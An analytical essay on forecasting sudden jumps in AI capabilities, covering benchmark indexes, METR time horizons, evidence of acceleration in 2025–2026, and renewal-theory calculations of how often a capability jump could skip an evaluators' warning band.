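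Their best forecast with hints used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of one trained with 10^23. It came within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard extrapolation from the same models missed by 13 points. This is especially impressive because the predicted model used at least a thousand times as much computation as the others. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and neither may exist for a dangerous task that nobody has yet accomplished.

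Developers can also train small models on the task itself. Snell and colleagues found that this *fine-tuning* makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They made forecasts using models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against larger ones. On MMLU, they could predict an ability that appeared at up to 4.3 times the computation used to train the forecasting models. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 times on a test of grammar. With computation growing fourfold a year, these forecasts would give about six months' to a year's notice. Predictions from still weaker models generally failed.

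Training many copies of a small model could reveal a skill before most runs learn it. If 10% of runs learn the skill, 22 runs give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs are affordable with small models, but these models may be too small to learn the skill at all.

The forecasting method that needs the fewest resources uses existing benchmark scores. Results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few underlying factors can summarise a model's abilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ruan and colleagues used such factors to predict performance on other tasks, including some abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or computation alone.

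Such patterns can become outdated. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of computation. Estimates from older models held up well for newer ones on four of six tasks. But in mathematical reasoning, the score attainable with the same amount of computation kept rising, so a forecast from older models would have been too low.

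In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. Their data came from the same study that had predicted the 17-task average to within a point, so an average can be easy to forecast even when many of the individual tasks are not. Small changes in method also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another that offered a different number of answer choices.

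Better experiments might prevent some of these failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. With 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't reliably estimate how prediction error falls as models grow, but with 256 they could. Even then, small errors compounded as the researchers extrapolated further. They studied general text prediction, which is usually easier to forecast than performance on a single task.

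Most of these tests involve abilities that researchers already knew some larger model had, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for instance, left out of their main results any case in which even the largest model scored zero. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked for false alarms directly by training small models that could never acquire a certain copying skill. An internal warning sign had predicted the skill well in one artificial language, but in another it gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not acquire the skill. Combining it with a second sign removed the false alarms, but Howe could design that combination only because researchers already understood how models learn this skill.

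## Jumps at the AI frontier since 2024

Averages over many tasks usually rise more smoothly than scores on single tasks, but since 2024 even these averages have sometimes risen much faster than before. A faster rise may be a *level shift*, a one-time increase after which the trend continues at its old rate, or a *slope change*, a lasting change in that rate. It may also reflect a change in the test rather than in the models.

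Suppose an index of ability has been rising by 15 points a year. A level shift of 10 points brings every later milestone forward by eight months. If the slope doubles instead, a milestone 10 points away arrives four months early, and one 60 points away arrives two years early. Testers who mistake a level shift for a slope change will expect later milestones too soon, and if they make the opposite mistake, they will have less time than they think.

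### Two scales for whole models

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results on many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

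A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The table shows the formula's predictions for three models on an easy and a hard benchmark, with a = 1.

| Ability θ | Easy benchmark (b = 0) | Hard benchmark (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The hard benchmark separates the two stronger models, which score almost the same on the easy one. The weakest model's score on the easy benchmark is enough to place it, so it doesn't need to be tested on the hard one. Benchmarks with overlapping ranges can therefore form a scale much longer than any one of them.

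The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, which makes the average rise between the two models about 18 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the method. Barry (2026) recommends this version in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* because its estimates of uncertainty are better justified.

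On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point adds the same amount to the log-odds of a model's score. The ECI is therefore a kind of logarithmic scale, on which even a heavy-tailed set of jumps in task length could look thin-tailed. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) also argues that no existing measure of AI has units that represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If so, people can rank models but can't strictly compare the sizes of two jumps at different points on the scale.

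METR's *time horizon* has more intuitive units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results on its tasks:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c − k × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes an expert. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If k is 0.7, the 80% horizon is two doublings shorter, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

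The horizon measures task length by how long human experts take, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, because an employee who knew the project would be faster.

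The horizons are less exact than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of its 228 tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error changed doubling times by less than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between them. Jumps measured in doublings are therefore more reliable than claims that a model has reached a particular horizon, such as eight hours.

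But equal ratios may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. They conclude that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so frontier models crossed this easy range on the way to GPT-5, and the scale may account for some of the apparent speed of progress in those years.

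### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up around then on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

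The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some point, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method penalises a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Epoch AI checked that this wasn't just an effect of more frequent releases by repeating the analysis with several ways of filling the gaps between releases.

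The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't been training them for. The series also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change.

It is more certain that progress accelerated than that it jumped. On each of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, predicted almost as well as the two lines. Within the same few months, developers let models use more computation per answer, trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning (in which a model practises and is rewarded for success), and had them write out their reasoning. If these changes arrived gradually, fitting two straight lines could make a smooth acceleration look like a jump.

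Time horizon data support a modest change in slope. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Growth in 2025 was thus around 50% faster than the historical rate, less than the two- to threefold change between Epoch AI's lines. Greenblatt had thought progress might be much faster, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and had finished several training runs far larger than GPT-4's. He saw no very large jumps from either.

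All three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the gain may have been smaller elsewhere.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because of what it called a leap in the model's hacking ability. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, included AECI, a version of the ECI that the company calculates itself. Anthropic fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and the result depended greatly on where the breakpoint was.

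| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Another choice | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio can more than double depending on the choice of breakpoint, as we'd expect if one model stood well above the trend. If the trend had stayed at 15.5 points a year but the last model scored 8 points above it, a line drawn to that model from a point on the trend seven months earlier would rise by 29 points a year. A line from two months earlier would rise by 64. A single jump could therefore produce slopes close to both of Anthropic's estimates. The two slopes don't prove that this happened, but they are only weak evidence that progress had become two or four times as fast.

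Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, also pointed towards a level shift because it returned to the old trend. But Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly the largest models were improving. A developer that introduces a bigger class of model may get one large gain from size and then improve at its earlier pace within each class.

The jump was also uneven across skills. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. An attacker has to do both, so the danger could have risen less than the exploitation score, though someone who already had a list of unpatched flaws would have gained the full benefit.

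### Did progress speed up after Mythos?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, supports a slope change. Using interviews and internal data on training, benchmark scores and computation, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate on AECI was 1.9 times.

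*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with public models alone, one could still argue that capability took a single step up at Mythos and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. But the unreleased models kept improving faster than the old rate after Mythos, which a single step can't explain.

A jump and a smaller slope change can also explain the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reanalysis of METR's graph, fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which matched the data quite well. The ratio rose to 1.69 when the faster slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it. Because the jump adds a free parameter, this fit should be at least as close as a single bend even if there was no jump. There are too few models, and the error bars are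 too wide, to tell how much of the rise came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out the Mythos family, the remaining models since the acceleration rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger Mythos ones. The smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on the output of the larger ones. In that case, a level shift in the larger models would temporarily steepen the trend in the smaller ones.

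A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of frontier companies' combined revenue, which, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. The record on a benchmark could accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. This can't explain METR's result, which covers a single company, but it could affect an industry-wide index like the ECI.

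#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. Hiring is a rival explanation, and two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted called it the biggest factor or one of the biggest.

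If AI did cause the doubling, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Capability depends on training computation and on better methods, and AI sped up only the methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If the two had contributed equally to earlier growth, methods would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in methods.

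Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the current speed-up to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

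The same reasoning suggests that the new slope won't maintain itself. Human labour still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice the earlier speed. If it increases faster than that, the slope will steepen again. So testers can't safely assume that the 2026 rate will last. Even forecasters who expected rapid automation were surprised. In the most aggressive model-based forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress this much by November.

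### When the test creates the jump

The size of a jump in time horizon can be very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. That is 1.3 doublings, or almost six months of progress at the 2025 rate. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured from the five-hour estimate, that range runs from almost no jump to 3.7 doublings. METR also measured GPT-5.2 in between, so the jump from one record to the next may have been smaller.

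The range was so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a jump from 16 hours to 100 would look much like a jump from 16 to 30. A test that runs short of hard tasks stops showing large jumps just as models reach the most worrying levels of capability.

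In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that ability on tasks with checkable answers was still growing exponentially. The commonly cited figure for recent years is a doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in METR's first study in 2025. Longer tasks leave some room to measure stronger models, but they also change the scale. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the recent rate of progress rose, partly because the tasks had changed.

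ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up. That is a rise of at least 5.9 in log-odds, about 28 times the median first improvement on a benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's fit.

This was eight months of progress and not necessarily one jump. The scores at the start and end are equally consistent with ten moderate improvements and with one enormous one. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing only the software around the model therefore raised the score by about 30 percentage points, as much as many jumps between generations.

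### How large are the latest steps?

A list of successive records is the best evidence on the size of jumps, but recent lists are short. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. If these models set records in that order, the record rose by 2 points twice, so the median and largest steps are the same. Because the scores are rounded, each step could be anywhere between 1 and 3 points.

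| | Median step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 2 | 2 |
| Months at 18 points a year (2024–2025 average) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Months at 28.8 points a year (Anthropic's lower estimate after its breakpoint) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second conversion is rough because AECI and the ECI are different indexes. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 12 points above GPT-5, which equals eight months of progress at the earlier rate, but the gap wasn't a single step because other models came out between them.

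Two steps are too few to estimate the tail. By the formula for the Hill estimator's standard error, an exponent estimated from two values would have an error of about 70% of the estimate, too large to distinguish a thin tail from an infinite mean. Even a much longer run of small steps would be only weak evidence that large ones are rare. A step ten times as large as these two would be 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If one record in 50 were set by a step that large, a run of 20 records would contain none about two-thirds of the time. If 20 records did contain none, the chance of such a step per record could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

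Small steps in the overall index can also hide larger ones in particular skills. GPT-6 Astra raised the overall record and set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A model could improve sharply in biology or hacking without moving the overall index much, so it gives poor warning of a specific danger.

Outsiders also learn about advances at the frontier after a delay. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR made these observations by September 23 and published them on November 9. At 29 points a year, AECI would have risen by almost 4 points between those dates, twice the size of each recent step in the ECI record.

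### Do benchmark jumps carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the best model available on September 1, the estimated horizon at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which were therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the estimates to the models those companies were using, they were still 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

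Part of this gap comes from Naam's comparison requiring an 80% success rate. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon in Naam's comparison. In real work, success seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, because even short tasks often fail for reasons such as missing context or unclear instructions.

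Critics also point out that if more than 20% of the tasks staff hand over are impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate. Staff may also give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Correcting for these effects could shrink Naam's ratios considerably, but probably wouldn't remove the gap. METR itself found in earlier work that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

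The growth of the gap between benchmark and real horizons matters more for the size of jumps than the gap itself. If real horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, a jump of two doublings on the benchmark would still be two doublings in practice. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. If so, benchmark jumps overstate real ones. But progress in real work can look slow or fast depending on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's success rate on the two- to four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, a rise of about 1 in log-odds.

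Two models with similar ECI scores can also differ in how useful they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two were roughly tied on the ECI.

Some gains do carry over when people and AI work together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment used only one task, and success on that task can be measured by a computer.

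Progress is harder to see where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These grades are too coarse to show whether the improvement came in one jump or many small steps, and a model just below the bar would look much like one far below it.

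## Calculating warning time from the size of jumps

We can calculate the chance of getting no warning from the sizes of jumps. Suppose the best measured capability rises only through jumps, with an average of λ jumps per year and sizes drawn independently from one distribution with mean μ. Suppose also that the capability threshold is far above today's record, and that testers have set an alarm below the threshold, leaving a warning band of width w between the two. If a single jump starts below the alarm and ends past the threshold, no model lands in the band and people get no warning.

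### The chance of no warning

Capability can be pictured as a long line with a mark at every record. A jump of size x skips a band of width w only if the whole band lies inside the jump, so x must be larger than w and the bottom of the band must fall within a stretch of length x − w. Since n jumps cover a distance of about nμ, the chance that some jump skips a distant band is the average of x − w, counting jumps smaller than w as zero, divided by μ.

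For example, suppose that jumps repeat the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 and that the band is 3 units wide. Only the jump of 6 can skip the band, and it does so when the bottom of the band falls in the first 3 units of that jump. Each sequence covers 10 units, so the chance of no warning is 30%, even though only one jump in five is large enough to skip the band.

For jumps of random size X, the general formula is

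chance of no warning = (1/μ) × ∫ P(X > x) dx

where the integral runs from w to infinity. This is a standard result in renewal theory, which studies events separated by independent random gaps, such as the failures of a light bulb that someone replaces each time it burns out. In this model, the gaps are amounts of capability instead of lengths of time. IISc's *Equilibrium renewal sequences*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, derive the formula for the wait between a fixed moment and the next event. Here that wait corresponds to how far the first record past the alarm overshoots it.

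If jumps have an exponential distribution, the integral gives

chance of no warning = e^(−w/μ)

For a power law with minimum m and a tail exponent α above 1, the mean is μ = αm/(α − 1). For any band at least as wide as m,

chance of no warning = (1/α) × (w/m)^(1−α)

With α = 2, for instance, the mean jump is 2m, so a band five mean jumps wide is 10m wide. The chance of no warning is then 1/2 × 1/10, or 5%.

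The lognormal needs the bell curve. If A(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and k = w/μ is the width of the band in mean jumps, then

chance of no warning = A(σ/2 − ln k/σ) − k × A(−σ/2 − ln k/σ)

The table applies these formulas to bands of four widths.

| Distribution of jump sizes | Band of 2 mean jumps | 5 mean jumps | 10 mean jumps | 50 mean jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
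| Exponential | 14% | 0.7% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| Power law, α = 3 | 4% | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.006% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 19% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.007% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 13% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 27% | 17% | 12% | 5% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 57% | 40% | 28% | 9% |

A heavier tail can leave more warning. In a band two mean jumps wide, the power law with α = 3 is less likely than the exponential to give no warning, because all its jumps are at least two-thirds of the mean and most are therefore similar in size. Its heavy tail matters more in wide bands. Doubling the width of the band squares the exponential's chance of no warning, so 0.7% becomes 0.005%, but it divides the power law's chance by only four when α = 3 and by only 1.4 when α = 1.5.

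How reliable the warning is also depends on the tail's parameters, not only on whether it is lognormal or a power law. A lognormal with σ = 1 gives less reliable warning than a power law with α = 3 until the band is about 50 mean jumps wide, and a lognormal with σ = 2 is worse than any of the power laws in the table. Power laws eventually give less reliable warning than lognormals, but only for bands wider than these. The row with σ = 1 is closest to the spread that Erdil and Sevilla fitted to improvements on AI benchmarks.

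The chance of no warning can be much higher than the share of jumps large enough to cause it. With α = 1.5, only 1.7% of jumps are larger than five mean jumps, but the chance of skipping a band of that width is 17%. Ross (2005) explains this effect, called the inspection paradox, in *Renewal Theory bits and pieces*. Larger jumps cover more of the line, so the jump that crosses any fixed point tends to be larger than average. It is twice the average size if jumps are exponential, and 2.7 times if they are lognormal with σ = 1. For a power law with α at or below 2, the expected size of the crossing jump is infinite.

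#### When the mean is infinite

The formulas fail for a power law with α at or below 1, because the mean jump is infinite. *The size of the last merger and time reversal in Λ-coalescents* (2017), a paper on a model of how family lines merge, states that in this case the chance of landing in a band of any fixed width falls to zero as the band gets further away. If jumps in capability had the exponents that Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for financial returns from patents, an alarm set a fixed amount below a distant threshold would almost never go off in time.

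This conclusion depends on whether the power law describes the amount each record adds to task length or the factor by which each record multiplies it. If it describes the factor, the jumps measured in doublings are exponentially distributed, and even with α = 1 the chance of skipping the band from one-hour to eight-hour tasks is only about 13%. An infinite mean is therefore much less alarming for the factor than for the amount added.

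### Average warning time

The average warning time is the same for every distribution with a finite mean. On average, w/μ records land in a distant band. Edward Kaplan (2025), in *Notes on Renewal Processes*, gives the reason: far enough from the start, the chance of an event in any short interval settles at the length of the interval divided by the mean gap, whatever the distribution of the gaps. After each record in the band, people wait 1/λ years on average for the next one. Multiplying the two gives

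average warning time = w / (μλ)

The average warning time is the width of the band divided by the average speed of progress. A heavy tail makes zero warning more likely, but warnings in the other cases are longer, so the average stays the same.

We can convert this into months using a band 12.5 points wide on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose about 15 points a year from April 2024. If records come six times a year and raise the index by 2.5 points on average, the band is five mean jumps wide and the average warning time is 12.5/15 of a year, or ten months. People almost always get some warning if jumps are exponential, but with α = 1.5 they get none about one time in six, and about twelve months on average the rest of the time.

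Even without a heavy tail, the warning time can be much shorter than its ten-month average. If jumps are exponential and records arrive at random times, there is about an 11% chance of less than three months' warning. A safety plan that takes three months to put in place would then fail much more often than the 0.7% in the table suggests.

All these results assume that the threshold is far away. Godrèche and Luck show in *Statistics of the occupation time of renewal processes* that for a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, the number of events approaches its long-run average slowly and varies widely around it. By their formula, if α = 1.5, a band 20 mean jumps above the current record still receives about 9% more records on average than w/μ. A nearby threshold therefore gives slightly more warning than the table implies, because there are fewer chances for a very large jump before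 reaching it.

### Steady progress between jumps

Some progress comes from improvements too small to count as jumps. If a share s of all progress comes from jumps and the rest is steady, the chance of no warning is s times the figure in the table. This follows from a theorem by Bertoin, van Harn and Steutel, restated in *Computing the Yaglom limit of Markov chains with a single exit state* (2024). If half of all progress is steady, the chance falls from 17% to about 9% for α = 1.5 and a band five mean jumps wide.

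The average warning time is still the width of the band divided by the total speed of progress. Steady progress makes warning more reliable, but it also shortens the average warning if it adds to the same jumps instead of replacing some of them.

### Infrequent tests and noisy scores

A model in the warning band gives warning only if someone tests it before another model passes the threshold. If testers measure the best model at fixed intervals, all the gains between two tests look like one jump, and the same formula applies with X as the total gain between tests. In the ten-month example with exponential jumps, the chance of no warning rises from 0.7% to about 5% if tests are three months apart, and to about 13% if six months apart. Developers' policies differ in how often they require tests.

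Errors in the scores also shrink the reliable part of the band. Epoch AI's 90% range for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's record-setting model of March 2025, was 142.6 to 147.3 points, or about 2.3 points on either side of the middle. With errors of that size, a model has to be about 2.3 points above the alarm for its score to set the alarm off 95% of the time. The reliable part of a 12.5-point band is then 10.2 points wide. This raises the chance of no warning from 0.7% to 1.7% if jumps are exponential, but only from 17% to 19% if they follow a power law with α = 1.5. More precise scores don't help much in the power-law case because most of the risk comes from enormous jumps.

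Testers could set the alarm 2.3 points lower to make up for the error, but they would get more false alarms. They would get some anyway, because a record is the highest of several noisy scores and so tends to overstate the model's ability. Noise also makes the jumps hard to measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2 points above the previous record-holder, OpenAI's o1, and their error ranges overlap.

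Estimates of the time horizon have even larger errors. METR (2026) had measured how long human experts took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wider than the gap between one-hour and eight-hour tasks.

### Jumps that cluster

Jumps may not be independent. Grace's historical cases suggest that one large jump may be a sign that more are coming.

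Clustering doesn't change the long-run chance of no warning, because the argument about positions on the line uses only the overall mix of jump sizes, not their order. But it makes the chance differ between periods. Suppose half of all progress comes in quiet periods, when jump sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 unit, and half in bursts, when the mean is 5 units. For a band 5 units wide, the chance of no warning is 0.7% in a quiet period and 37% in a burst, or about 19% overall. Testers whose data all come from a quiet period would estimate 0.7%, which is far too low if models reach the threshold during a burst.

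Records can also cluster in time. In the ECI data, 96 days separated o1-mini from o1, and 104 days separated o1 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then set the next record only 16 days later. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the only model to land in a warning band, people would have had 16 days to act. Short gaps like this are likely when several companies compete, because each company's schedule depends on its own training runs and sometimes on its rivals' announcements.

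### Faster progress

Faster progress can shorten warning time even if the tail stays the same. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. At 8 points a year, models would take 19 months on average to cross a 12.5-point band. They would take ten months at 15 points a year, and about five at 28.8, the lower of Anthropic's two estimates on its own version of the index.

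The same is true of task length. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as in METR's first study, models take 21 months on average to go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, they take 12.

If progress keeps accelerating while models are in the band, they cross it sooner than their speed at the bottom would suggest. Let v be the speed when models enter the band and g the rate at which speed grows. The time to cross is then

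(1/g) × ln(1 + gw/v)

Suppose that progress is 15 points a year now and its speed doubles every year, so g = ln 2, or 0.69. Models that enter a 12.5-point band today would cross it in 7.9 months, instead of the ten months it would take at a constant speed. Models that enter it a year from now would take 4.4 months, and those that enter it two years from now would take 2.3 months. An alarm set below a distant threshold could therefore give much less notice than its designers expected when they chose the width of the band.

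Progress can speed up through more frequent records or larger jumps. If records become more frequent but jumps stay the same size, warning time shortens and the chance of no warning doesn't change. If jumps double in size, a band that was five mean jumps wide becomes two and a half wide, and the chance of no warning rises from 0.7% to 8% for exponential jumps and from 17% to 24% for a power law with α = 1.5.

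Testers can miss a gradual acceleration if they keep updating their baseline for normal progress. For this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends comparing new models with the trend over a fixed period. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 30% a year and testers raise an alarm when it reaches double their baseline. They will never raise it if they compare each year with the one before, because the ratio is always 1.3, but they will raise it within three years if they compare every year with the same starting year.

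### How much a quiet record proves

A heavy-tailed process often produces long runs of small jumps, so such a run doesn't rule out large ones. If jumps follow a power law with tail exponent α, the probability that none of the last 50 was more than ten times the minimum size is (1 − 10^(−α))^50.

| Tail exponent α | Chance that 50 jumps include none above ten times the minimum | Jumps needed to make such a record less than 5% likely |
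|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 61% | about 300 |
| 1.5 | 20% | about 95 |

So 50 quiet jumps are some evidence against α = 1.5, but they hardly help distinguish α = 2 from α = 3. At six records a year, testers would need about 16 years of quiet jumps to make α = 1.5 look implausible, and about 50 years for α = 2.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the three exponents are equally likely. For a band five mean jumps wide, their average chance of no warning is about 8%. After 50 quiet jumps, they should lower their probability for α = 1.5 from 33% to 11%, and the average chance of no warning falls to 4%. More than half of that 4% comes from the possibility that α is 2 or 1.5.

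Jumps large enough to skip the band matter most, and they are rarer still. With α = 1.5 and a band five mean jumps wide, there is a 42% chance that none of 50 jumps is that large. People could easily have seen no such jump and still face a 17% chance of no warning.

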